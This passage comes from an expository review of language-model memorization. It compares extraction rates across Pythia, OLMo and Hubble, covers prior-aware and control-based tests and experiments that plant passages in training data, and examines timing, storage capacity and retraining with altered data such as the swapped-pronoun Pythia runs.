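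In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average loss on memorized passages diverged from the average loss on other passages within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages correctly, although many of these passages still failed the exact-match test. At that step, a simple classifier based on the model's loss on a passage distinguished memorized passages from the others with 84.4% accuracy. Adding measurements of how training updates affected the passage raised this to 90.6%.

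The classifier's accuracy was measured on a sample in which half the passages are memorized, but the 1-billion-parameter model memorizes only about 0.9% of the corpus. If the classifier made errors equally often on memorized and non-memorized passages, only about 8% of the passages it flagged in the whole corpus would be memorized. The real figure could be somewhat higher, because half of the non-memorized passages in the sample were highly repeated, which made them unusually hard to distinguish from memorized ones. The classifier might still help to rank a short list of sensitive passages.

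The same experiments suggest why larger models memorize more. For each passage, Eichin and colleagues estimated whether updates from other text would improve or worsen the model's prediction of it. These updates tended to undo what the model had learned about heavily repeated passages, so the model needed the repetitions to relearn them. This forgetting was weaker in larger models, and there was little of it for rare memorized passages at any model size. The estimates rely on simulated updates, since EleutherAI did not publish the optimizer states.

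Memorization was also harder to forecast in larger models. At step 10,000 of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, forecasts based on loss alone were 77.3% accurate, compared with 84.4% for the 1-billion-parameter model, because larger models have fairly low loss even on passages they haven't memorized.

### How much extractable text is just predictable?

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, tried to remove predictable text from the count. Their starting point is Bayes' rule. If P(s | p) is the probability that the model continues prompt p with s, then

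P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

A continuation can be probable because it is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large, or because it is tied to this particular prompt, which makes the remaining ratio large. A model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" may simply have learned that John Doe is a common placeholder name. The prior-aware test therefore counts a passage as memorized only if it meets two conditions:

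P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

To estimate P(s), the researchers gave the model 5,000 random prompts from the training data and averaged the probability of s after each. They set m at 1% for continuations of four tokens and 0.01% for continuations of 50. The threshold n is the average ratio for stock phrases such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon", and they recalculated it for every model.

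The ratio separates some cases clearly. A passage ending with the name of Leon Jaworski, a prosecutor in the Watergate scandal, scored 3.0, while one ending with "Autonomie Club" scored 3,358.

Tiwari and colleagues ran the test on OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion. Larger models had more extractable passages and more that passed the test, but the number of extractable passages rose faster, so the share that passed generally fell. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of extractable passages failed. Four-token names of people, places and organizations, many of them famous, had the highest failure rate.

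The number of memorized passages still grew with model size, but the falling share means that a plain extraction count exaggerates how fast. This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 control, where predictable completions did not increase. But that control used 50-token continuations and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. A four-token name is much easier to guess than a 50-token continuation, and a 13-billion-parameter model has learned many more names.

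There are three reasons to treat the size of the effect with caution. For 50-token continuations, only 4 to 29 passages passed the test in any OPT model, at any threshold the researchers used, so a trend in their share rests on very little data. The threshold n also changes from one model to the next, and small models tend to have compressed ratios, so part of the trend could come from the thresholds. Finally, the study treats the Pile as OPT's training data, but OPT's developers altered it, so some test passages may never have been in the training data.

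Tiwari and colleagues also compared their ratio with a more direct measure, the difference between a model trained with a passage and one trained without it. On 50 passages and small models, the correlation was 0.71, which is high enough to rank passages but not to determine the exact share that is memorized.

### Rates and counts across model families

The extraction rate is the share of passages in the corpus that a model can reproduce. Multiplying it by the number of passages in the corpus gives the number the model can reproduce. If a corpus grows by half and the rate falls by a fifth, that number rises by 20%, because 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Additional text can lower the rate because most of it may occur only once, and because a model of fixed size has to store what it learns from all of it in the same number of parameters.

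In a fixed-token suite such as Pythia, the rate and the count always rise and fall together, but in a proportional suite the count can grow with model size while the rate falls. The rate for similar text matters to someone whose private letter is in the corpus, while the count matters to a developer worried about the total amount of exposed text.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compares 20 models from six families, including Pythia, three generations of OLMo and the code models StarCoder. The tests used 300,000 passages from each source in a family's training data, with 32-token prompts and 32-token continuations. Within each family, the memorization rate rose by a roughly constant factor each time model size increased by a given factor. Between families, the rate differed by up to 100 times, from about 0.1% for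 the smallest first-generation OLMo to nearly 10% for StarCoder, which trained only on code.

Olmo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at equal size. Dividing the published counts by the number of passages sampled gives approximate rates:

| Model | Passages tested | Memorized | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.2 million | 60,509 | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 14.4 million | about 164,000 | 1.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 4.2 million | 96,284 | 2.3% |
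| Olmo 3 32B | 14.4 million | about 245,000 | 1.7% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rate to Olmo 3's larger corpus, and add that the absolute number of memorized passages still grew. The counts in the table are weak evidence for that growth, because the researchers tested more than three times as many passages for Olmo 3, whose data has 48 sources compared with OLMo 2's 14. Multiplying each rate by the number of training tokens gives a fairer estimate. For the 7-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 has about 20% more memorized text than OLMo 2 by this estimate, with 5.9 trillion training tokens compared with 3.9 trillion. This figure is rough, since the samples weight every source equally regardless of its share of the corpus.

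Corpus size probably isn't the whole explanation for the lower rate either. The 32-billion-parameter models trained on similar amounts of text, up to 6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 and 5.5 trillion for Olmo 3, yet the gap between their rates is just as wide. The sources also differ, and about a quarter of the passages that OLMo 2 7B memorized come from one collection of instruction data that is not among Olmo 3's sources. Testing whether more text lowers the rate requires changing only the corpus size. One purpose of planting known passages in the training data is to allow such a test.

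### What can distort a size trend

If a sample contains many repeated passages, the trend in memorization across model sizes mostly describes repeated text. Chen and colleagues found that code from GitHub made up 79% of the passages memorized by the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and 91% of those memorized by the 160-million-parameter model. The largest model had memorized 27 of 300,000 passages from Enron emails, which are closer to private correspondence. A report on privacy should therefore give the memorization rate separately for each kind of text and each level of repetition.

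The choice of sources alone can change the overall rate considerably. The 12-billion-parameter model's rate is about 0.2% in this sample, but Biderman and colleagues found 1.62% with the same prompt and continuation lengths. The most obvious difference is that this sample drew equal numbers of passages from each source and left out several sources for copyright reasons, while Biderman and colleagues tested every training passage.

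A model can reproduce predictable text without having memorized it, and the best check is to run the same test on similar text that the model has never trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) did this for OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. With 50-token prompts and 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the matching floor for unseen passages was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only unseen passage that matched contained text from before the cutoff.

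They turned this comparison into a test with a known error rate. Every passage gets a score, such as the probability that the model produces the true continuation. If N unseen passages serve as controls, the p-value for a training passage is

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a passage counts as memorized only if it scores above the fifth-highest control. By this standard, after subtracting the expected false positives, the model had memorized 2.64% of the 50-token continuations and 1.06% of the 10-token ones. The uncorrected rate was higher for the 10-token continuations.

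Larger models usually predict unseen text better, so a comparison across sizes needs a separate control on unseen text for each size. The tenth of the Pile that the standard Pythia models never trained on is an obvious source of that text, provided that researchers first remove passages with near-copies in the training portion.

A longer prompt reveals more memorization, as the rise from 33% to 65% in GPT-Neo showed. It also makes unmemorized text easier to predict. In the uniform sample, GPT-2 was nearly twice as accurate with 950-token prompts as with 50-token ones. The effect depends on the length of the prompt, not the document, since the memorization rate barely changed when Carlini and colleagues kept the prompt the same and varied the passage length.

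Chen and colleagues found that larger models generally needed fewer tokens to reproduce a memorized passage, and Pythia models often needed less than half of the 32 prompt tokens. A short prompt could therefore make the difference between sizes look larger than a long prompt would. Tokenizer differences also complicate comparisons between model families. Some passages that are 64 tokens long in OLMo 2's tokenizer are only 46 tokens long in Llama 2's.

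Under exact matching, a passage doesn't count as memorized if the model gets even one token wrong. When Eichin and colleagues retested passages that the earlier Pythia study had listed as memorized, 10% to 20% no longer matched. They suspect the cause is tiny rounding differences between computers. Changing one token in 200 would be enough to lose about 15% of 32-token matches.

Strict matching can also count against larger models when they correct errors in the training text. One training passage contained the misspelling "United Kingdo". The 125-million GPT-Neo model reproduced the error, while the 2.7-billion and 6-billion models corrected it and so failed the test. Such cases are rare. Under a strict comparison, Carlini and colleagues found 35 passages that only the smallest model had memorized and 2,860 that only the largest had.

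A model may also reproduce a different training passage that begins the same way. For passages with 100 copies in the training data, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data. Counting only the expected continuation missed about half of the copied text.

Finally, most people don't use models with greedy decoding, since chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a 90% probability, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, but random sampling does so only about once in 200 attempts. Sampling may also produce a passage that greedy decoding misses. If the passage has probability q on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so for q = 1%, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance. *Measuring memorization in language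 models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses this kind of calculation on Pythia and GPT-Neo and finds it more reliable than a single greedy attempt.

The number of attempts can greatly change the result. Cooper and colleagues compared the novel *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author, and found that the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel. But only 12.3% of it would appear word for word with 95% probability within 100,000 attempts. They therefore reserve "extractable" for passages that both pass the comparison with controls and appear within a realistic number of attempts. A study of model size should state whether it measured the memorized share or the share a user could realistically obtain, because the two need not grow at the same rate.

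## Planting text to separate model size from corpus size

Extraction rates measure how much training text a model can reproduce, but not why. A model may reproduce a passage because it trained on many copies or because the passage is easy to predict. In natural text, passages with many copies are often predictable too. A software licence, for example, appears in thousands of documents and is full of stock phrases.

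Planting text at random lets researchers separate the effects of repetition, model size and corpus size. They choose a set of passages, randomly assign how many copies of each to add to the corpus, and then train the model. Each copy count gets about the same mix of simple and difficult passages, so if the model does better on passages with 16 copies than on those with none, the copies caused the difference. Training a larger model on the same corpus shows the effect of model size, and adding the same copies to a longer corpus shows the effect of corpus size.

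Substitutes for random assignment are less reliable, as Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. Some researchers compare a leaked test question with a paraphrase that the model never trained on, but the paraphrase may differ from the original in other ways. Dropping the leaked questions makes the test too easy if the difficult ones leaked more often.

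### How the Hubble suite works

Wei and colleagues built Hubble for this kind of experiment. Its eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpus lengths (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two kinds of data. The "standard" models trained on ordinary web text, and the "perturbed" models trained on the same text with planted passages. The researchers prepared the perturbed data in four steps:

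1. **Choosing the text.** They collected book and Wikipedia passages, fictional biographies with birthdays and email addresses, court records, chat logs and exam questions.
2. **Removing existing copies.** They searched the corpus for the longer passages and deleted 7,540 matching documents, less than 0.002% of the total. Short passages would have matched too many documents, so they dropped any that already appeared in the corpus.
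3. **Assigning copies at random.** Each passage got 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. Fewer passages got the higher counts, and those with 0 copies served as a control group.
4. **Inserting the copies.** They placed each copy between two documents in a randomly chosen training sequence and cut the sequence back to its normal length without cutting the planted passage.

The insertions total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the shorter corpus and 0.016% of the longer one. In earlier experiments, a model could get noticeably worse when repeated data exceeded about 3% of its corpus. The perturbed Hubble models did about as well as the standard ones on general benchmarks.

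Hubble also holds some things constant that Pythia does not. Both model sizes used the same learning rates, and the shorter corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the longer one. But Hubble has only two model sizes, with one run for each combination of model size and corpus size.

Random assignment can still fail if passages in different groups overlap. Many questions in one planted test, ELLie, share their first sentence, and the researchers' duplicate check missed this. Some questions about a given sentence were planted 16 times and others not at all. The perturbed models answered more than half of the unplanted questions correctly, while the standard models answered almost none, so the test can't be used to study dilution. The fictional biographies have a milder version of this problem because they share a template. The perturbed models predicted the unplanted biographies better than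 the standard models did, so the standard model is a cleaner baseline than the zero-copy group.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes another way to keep easily predicted passages from distorting the result. The researchers first measured how well a model that had never trained on their book excerpts could predict them. They then divided the excerpts into 12 groups of similar average difficulty and planted each group in the training data a different number of times, from 1 to 128. They trained only 3-billion-parameter models, so the experiment does not test the effect of model size.

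### The effect of model size

To compare the two sizes, Wei and colleagues used membership tests, which try to tell which passages a model trained on. The simplest one uses the model's loss on each passage. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen planted passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen passage from the zero-copy group. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The scores for the models trained on 500 billion tokens are:

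| Planted text | Model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 1B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| | 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fictional biographies | 1B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| | 8B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU exam questions | 1B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
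| | 8B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard 8-billion-parameter model, which never trained on the planted passages, scored between 0.46 and 0.55 on the same groups. The random assignment therefore seems to have worked. On the single-copy groups it scored 0.49 to 0.52, so the perturbed model's scores of 0.53 to 0.54 are at most weak evidence of memorization.

These scores give s, the effect of doubling the parameters while keeping the corpus fixed. The models have 1.2 and 8.3 billion parameters, which are about 2.8 doublings apart. At 16 copies, s is about 0.06 per doubling for books, 0.07 for biographies and 0.10 for exam questions. At 256 copies it is zero because both models have perfect scores, and at one copy it is close to zero because neither model remembers much. A study that tested only one copy count could therefore find a large effect of model size or none, depending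 on the count.

Comparing how many copies each model needs to reach the same score is more informative. For books, the larger model scores 0.73 with 16 copies, while the smaller one needs 64, four times as many. Interpolating between the columns gives factors of roughly 3 for biographies and 8 for exam questions. The larger model, which has seven times the parameters, therefore needs roughly an eighth to a third as many copies.

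Part of this difference may come from depth, since the larger model has 36 layers and the smaller one 16. Wei and colleagues tested this by training models with 8, 16 and 32 layers but the same number of parameters. The deeper models memorized only slightly more, so depth probably explains little of the difference.

### The effect of corpus size

To estimate t, the effect of doubling the training tokens, a researcher has to keep the model and the planted copies the same. As the number of copies increased, memorization of nearly every kind of planted text rose more slowly in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and it means that t is negative while s is positive.

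The researchers report the dilution results mostly as plots, which show the direction of t more clearly than its size. With 100 billion tokens, an attacker who already knew most of a person's biography could infer the missing detail almost every time after 16 copies. In a harder test, the model had to match a chat user's personality to one of ten usernames. The best result, 34% on chats with 64 copies, came from the large model trained on the small corpus, the combination that should memorize most if s is positive and t is negative.

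Suppose that, for a given model size, memorization of a planted passage depends only on its share of the corpus. A corpus five times as long would then reduce memorization as much as planting a fifth as many copies. The larger model needs between a third and an eighth as many copies as the smaller one, so by this rough calculation, memorization would be about the same in the small model trained on the small corpus and the large model trained on the large one. Running the same membership test on two of the public models, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion, would test this.

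For planted exam questions, raw accuracy would be a misleading measure because the larger models are also better at exams. The standard models' accuracy on MMLU shows how much:

| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.9% | 25.7% |
| 8B | 28.0% | 53.9% |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy. The extra parameters add 3 points with the short corpus and 28 with the long one, so the effect of model size depends strongly on corpus size. Calculating either effect on memorization requires first subtracting the standard model's accuracy from the perturbed model's.

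The number of copies needed to detect memorization also depends on how it is measured. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the effect on loss was already significant for Wikipedia passages with 4 copies, but the effect on exact reproduction of the next tokens was significant only from 16 copies.

Wei and colleagues recommend dilution, along with removing duplicates, to reduce the risk of memorizing sensitive text. But their experiment kept the number of copies fixed, and a larger web corpus usually contains more copies of a popular passage. If copies grow in step with the corpus, dilution gives little protection. It should help most with text that appears in only a few places, such as a private letter. The results also don't show whether dilution weakens backdoors, since a few malicious documents might have a lasting effect that a single passage does not.

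### Does it matter when a model trains on a passage?

A longer corpus also spreads the copies further apart. With 16 copies, the Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens gets one about every 3,000 steps, and the model trained on 500 billion gets one about every 15,000. Dilution could therefore be a form of forgetting, in which the model forgets a passage before it gets the next copy. Four studies are relevant to this, and their results appear to conflict.

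**Pythia's memorized passages.** Biderman and colleagues expected a model to memorize more of what it trained on late, because it would have had less time to absorb that text into its general knowledge. They divided the training sequences of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model into batches of 512, in training order, and used the test with 32-token prompts and continuations described earlier to count the memorized ones in each. If position makes no difference and sequences are memorized independently, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution:

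P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

Here k is the number of memorized sequences in a batch and λ is its average. The 1.62% memorization rate given earlier makes λ about 8.3. The counts fitted the distribution very well, with or without deduplication, so the researchers concluded that training order has little effect on memorization.

This test can miss a gradual trend, because it compares the overall spread of the counts with the spread the formula predicts. If the memorization rate rose steadily from 10% below its average to 10% above it during training, the variance of the counts would be only about 3% larger than predicted, which is hard to see on a plot. A rise from 30% below to 30% above would add about 25% and should be visible. The result therefore rules out a large effect of position on this measure but not a small one.

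Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter Hubble models on 100 billion tokens, with the planted passages confined to one half or one quarter of the run. The model that saw the passages only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while the model that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw them throughout the run. In intermediate checkpoints, memorization rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked after the last one and then faded, even for passages with 256 copies.

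**Average effects in Pythia.** The estimates by Lesci and colleagues described earlier depend on how well the same model would have predicted a passage without training on it, which nobody can observe. The researchers solved this with difference-in-differences, a method from economics that uses the change in an untreated group to estimate what would have happened to the treated group anyway. Their estimate for passages that the model trained on at step g, measured at checkpoint c, is:

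effect(g, c) = [Y_c(trained) − Y_(g−1)(trained)] − [Y_c(unseen) − Y_(g−1)(unseen)]

Y is the average log-probability that the model gives a whole passage, and the unseen passages come from held-out data. Suppose this average rises between the two checkpoints by 100 for the trained passages and by 60 for the unseen ones. The model would have improved by about 60 on the trained passages anyway, so training on them accounts for the other 40.

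The method assumes that if the model had not seen the training passages, its predictions of them would have improved as much as its predictions of the unseen ones. It also assumes that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. Duplicates break this second assumption because an earlier copy of a passage improves the model's prediction of it before step g, and the formula leaves that gain out. This is one reason to use the deduplicated Pythia models, as the researchers did. They measured 100 training passages from each block of 1,000 steps, plus 2,000 unseen passages.

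Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. The 70-million-parameter model had no lasting memorization at all. In the others, the gain shrank after training moved on to other text and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. The overall pattern over training was similar across sizes. Because of the recency effect described earlier, Lesci and colleagues recommended that text be placed early in the run if a model shouldn't memorize it.

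Eichin and colleagues concluded from the gap in loss described above that much of the memorization in Pythia happens early in training. The gap opened by step 256 for heavily repeated passages and by about step 1,000 for passages with at most five copies.

The result for rare passages is hard to explain by memorization. Step 1,000 is 0.7% of the way through training, so if five copies are scattered at random, the chance that the model has trained on any of them by then is about 3%. Most of the rare passages must therefore have been easier to predict before the model trained on them, perhaps because they were simple or resembled other text in the corpus. The early gap is useful for forecasting which passages a model will memorize, but it is weak evidence that the model has already memorized them. For passages with a thousand copies, the chance that the model has trained on at least one is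 over 80% by step 256, so their early gap could well come from training.

### Why the timing results probably don't conflict

The Poisson result and Hubble's timed insertions are compatible if most of the passages that Pythia memorized have several copies. If ten copies of a passage are scattered at random, the chance that they all fall in the first quarter of training is about one in a million, and the last copy comes on average 91% of the way through. The passage keeps recurring during training, so the position of any one copy hardly matters. Hubble's first-quarter model, by contrast, was trained on up to 256 copies of a passage in 12,000 steps and then none for 36,000.

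The two kinds of study also measured different passages. Biderman and colleagues counted only sequences that the model could reproduce exactly, while Lesci and colleagues averaged over all kinds of passages, almost none of which the model could reproduce. A typical passage can leave a small trace that fades, while a few unusual ones stay extractable wherever they appear. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from the different measures and statistical methods.

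The result from the deduplicated Pythia run is harder to explain. Those models trained a second time on the text from roughly the first 45,000 steps, which should have raised memorization of that text, yet the Poisson distribution still fitted. The effect may have been too small to detect, or the memorized sequences may mostly have been standard text shared by many otherwise different documents, which removing near-duplicate documents would leave in place.

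A model may not keep everything it first learns from a passage, so it also helps to consider learning and retention separately. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, cites evidence that models absorb passages most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, but that memorization of recent text jumps at the end of a run. Both can be true if the model learns quickly early on and then forgets.

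Putting a passage with few copies early in training probably reduces the risk that the finished model reproduces it, but it won't help with text that recurs throughout the corpus. The evidence from planted text also covers only 1-billion-parameter models, and larger Pythia models forgot less, so early placement may protect less at larger sizes. Biderman and colleagues recommend early placement for a different reason, which is that the developer has a better chance of noticing before the run ends if the model memorizes a sensitive passage.

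### How memorization capacity grows with size

Planted passages show how well a model remembers particular text, but not how much it could store in total. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) measured total storage in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* by training models on random sequences of zeros and ones. The earlier digits in such a sequence don't help predict the next one, so a model can only beat chance by memorizing the sequence.

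They created 100,000 sequences of 100 digits each and showed the model some far more often than others, with frequency falling in proportion to rank. A sequence counted as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly. The number of memorized sequences grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of parameters, in both one-layer and twelve-layer models. The capacity was about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. The 90% threshold may make this estimate somewhat high, since storing 100 random digits with 10% errors takes only about 53 bits. They used the same learning rate for every model size, and the fit excludes their largest models, which failed to train properly.

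In most other experiments with random data, capacity also grows linearly with the number of parameters, but the slope varies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.78 bits per parameter, while Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated 3.6 for GPT-style models in *How much do language models memorize?* The amount of repetition is one reason for such differences. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work that found 2 bits per parameter when a model trained on each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it trained on each fact 100 times. In its own experiments, by contrast, the number of parameters needed outside the embeddings grew only with the square of the logarithm of the number of facts. The embeddings were also trained, so they may have stored part of the information.

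Extraction from a real corpus need not grow linearly with model size, even though capacity does. In Pythia, the memorized share grew far more slowly than the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until their capacity is full and then begin to generalize, after which their memorization of particular examples declines. Every Pythia model was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, so all of them are probably well past that point.

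Hubble suggests the same. Judging by the number of passages in each group, the planted text contains very roughly 4 million tokens, not counting repeated copies. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, storing a token takes at most 16 bits, so all the planted text would fit in about 70 million bits. At 0.5 bits per parameter, the smaller Hubble model could hold about 600 million bits, but it failed to retain most of the passages with few copies. Competition from the rest of the corpus is therefore a more likely limit than the model's capacity.

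Size may also affect how quickly a model memorizes. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer repetitions, as with the Hubble models. When they replaced all the sequences halfway through training, the models forgot the old set but learned the new one faster than the first. Practice had made them better at memorizing, even though the sequences had nothing in common. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some new sequences after a single presentation.

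By contrast, Eichin and colleagues report that larger Pythia models did not memorize faster. The learning rate may explain the difference. Pythia's larger models trained with lower rates, so each copy changed them less, while the models in the other two experiments used the same rate at every size. Retraining one of the larger Pythia models for a few thousand steps at a small model's learning rate would test this, if the run stays stable.

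## Rerunning training with altered data

Planted passages can be used to measure how well models of different sizes retain particular text, but not to test whether some feature of the ordinary training text causes a behaviour such as gender bias. That test requires a data intervention, which means changing the feature and training again. Repeating a whole run takes as much computing as the original, so many studies repeat only part of it, starting from a saved checkpoint.

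### How a restart works

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to choose which training data to alter. For example, to test whether a model can name the capital of France because many training documents mention both "Paris" and "France", a researcher picks test questions that the model answers correctly at some checkpoint and searches the data it trained on just before that checkpoint for documents with both words. The researcher then edits those documents so that the words no longer appear together, repeats that stretch of training, and compares the new model's answers with the original's.

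The restart itself has six steps:

1. Pick a checkpoint. An earlier one leaves more text to alter but takes more computing.
2. Load the weights and the optimizer state. The optimizer keeps running averages of earlier updates, and without them the first new updates would differ from the original ones even on identical text.
3. Continue the learning-rate schedule from the checkpoint's step. If the schedule began again at its peak, the updates could be several times too large.
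4. Load the batches that followed the checkpoint in the original run, in the same order.
5. Change one property of that text. An edit that adds or removes tokens can shift the boundaries of later passages, so replacements should have the same length where possible.
6. Finish the run and give the altered and untouched models the same tests.

### Checking the restart before changing anything

The researcher should first restart training on the original text and check whether the result matches the published model. An exact match is unlikely on different hardware, as the attempts to retrain Pythia's 2.8B model showed. Any difference in test scores shows how much they move when the data stays the same, though a large difference suggests a mistake, such as the wrong batch order. The altered model is best compared with this unaltered restart, because both ran on the same machines with the same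 software.

A stricter check is possible when one team does all the training. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) used 32 pretraining runs to measure the effect of a single example, and computed a digest of the weights at the last checkpoint before the example appeared. A digest is a short code that would almost certainly differ if even one weight did, so two runs with the same digest were identical up to that point.

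In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the official 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, starting from Ai2's checkpoint and optimizer state. They reconstructed the data order from its seed and replaced 24,081 of the 12.2 million blocks of text, about 0.2%, with new documents. They checked every inserted block against a list fixed in advance and audited the order afterwards. Ai2's own run with the same seed served as the control.

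Even with this much care, comparing the two runs directly would have been misleading. The altered model gave a higher probability to arXiv papers that the researchers never inserted, by 0.042 nats (units of log-probability) per token, apparently because it had trained on other arXiv papers. The inserted papers gained only 0.023 more than similar papers that the researchers had held out by coin flip. Looking only at the inserted papers would probably have overestimated the effect of including a particular paper almost threefold. An intervention study therefore also needs test items that the change should not affect.

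### Replacing masculine pronouns in Pythia

Biderman and colleagues used restarts to test whether the frequency of gendered pronouns in the training text causes gender bias. They took the deduplicated Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, a set that does not include the doubtful 2.8-billion model. For each model, they repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training (7% of the run, or about 10,000 steps) with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens (21%). At Pythia's training speeds, these five partial runs take about 4,500 GPU-hours, compared with about 43,700 for training the four sizes from the start.

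They measured bias with two benchmarks. WinoBias contains sentences such as "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were." The model chooses whether "him" or "her" could replace the second "the librarian". A score of 1 means that it always picks the pronoun that fits the stereotype, and 0.5 means that it shows no preference. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of similar sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

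On WinoBias, the altered models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often at every size. The 6.9-billion-parameter model began the repeated stretch of training preferring the stereotyped pronoun and ended it preferring the other one. On CrowS-Pairs, bias also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. General ability declined little. Biderman and colleagues found no major drop in accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word test.

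The pronouns are the likely cause of the shift, because the altered and original runs otherwise trained on the same text in the same order. The effect also seems to grow with model size. Pythia's learning rates strengthen the evidence for this trend, because the smallest model had the highest rate and should have changed most if the rate determined the response.

It is less clear whether larger models are more biased to begin with. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models show less stereotyped bias on WinoBias because they can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns, but show more bias on CrowS-Pairs because they are better at learning correlations. Greater capacity can't explain both trends without an account of how the benchmarks differ.

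The benchmarks are open to doubt. Neither was designed for models that continue text, so Biderman and colleagues had to adapt both. Earlier researchers had questioned the validity of the original CrowS-Pairs, and although the experiment used a revised version, its scores fluctuated during training. Each altered model also comes from a single run, and the PolyPythias results described earlier showed that bias scores vary a lot between seeds. Biderman and colleagues describe no restart with unaltered data, so there is no direct estimate of how much the scores would have changed without the alteration.

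A score near 0.5 on WinoBias is also ambiguous. If half the correct answers are masculine and half feminine, a model that always chooses "her" scores 0.5, just like an unbiased model. The altered text contained almost no masculine pronouns, so some of the improvement could come from a general preference for feminine ones. That preference would not explain a score below 0.5, so the reversal at 6.9 billion parameters is stronger evidence that the model's associations with particular occupations changed.

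Others can examine these questions without repeating the training, because EleutherAI has published the altered 1.4-billion-parameter model, which it recommends only for studying the influence of gendered pronouns. It has also published a version trained on altered data for longer, *pythia-intervention-long-1.4b-deduped* (2023). Scoring "him" and "her" separately for each occupation would show whether the models had lost a stereotype or come to prefer one pronoun.

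### Why the term-frequency result is only a correlation

Biderman and colleagues did not alter the training text in their study of term frequency. They asked the models questions such as "What is 24 times 7?" and counted how often the first number appeared in the text each checkpoint had trained on. The table gives the gap in multiplication accuracy, in percentage points, between the most common tenth of the numbers and the rarest tenth, using prompts with four worked examples.

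| Training step | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Biderman and colleagues date the start of the link to about step 65,000, but the gap in the two larger models had already reached about 30 points by step 39,000, so the change looks more gradual. They found a similar pattern across sizes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using counts of the people, places and things in each question and answer. The multiplication gap also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, it was 4 points in the finished 2.8-billion-parameter model and 42 points in the 12-billion-parameter model.

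Since every size trained on the same text, differences in how often numbers appear can't explain why the larger models have wider accuracy gaps between common and rare numbers. But the results don't show that a number's frequency affects accuracy. Common numbers such as 10 and 20 are also easy to multiply, so the models might do better on them even if all numbers appeared equally often. The narrow gaps in the smallest models are hard to interpret because those models got few answers right for any number.

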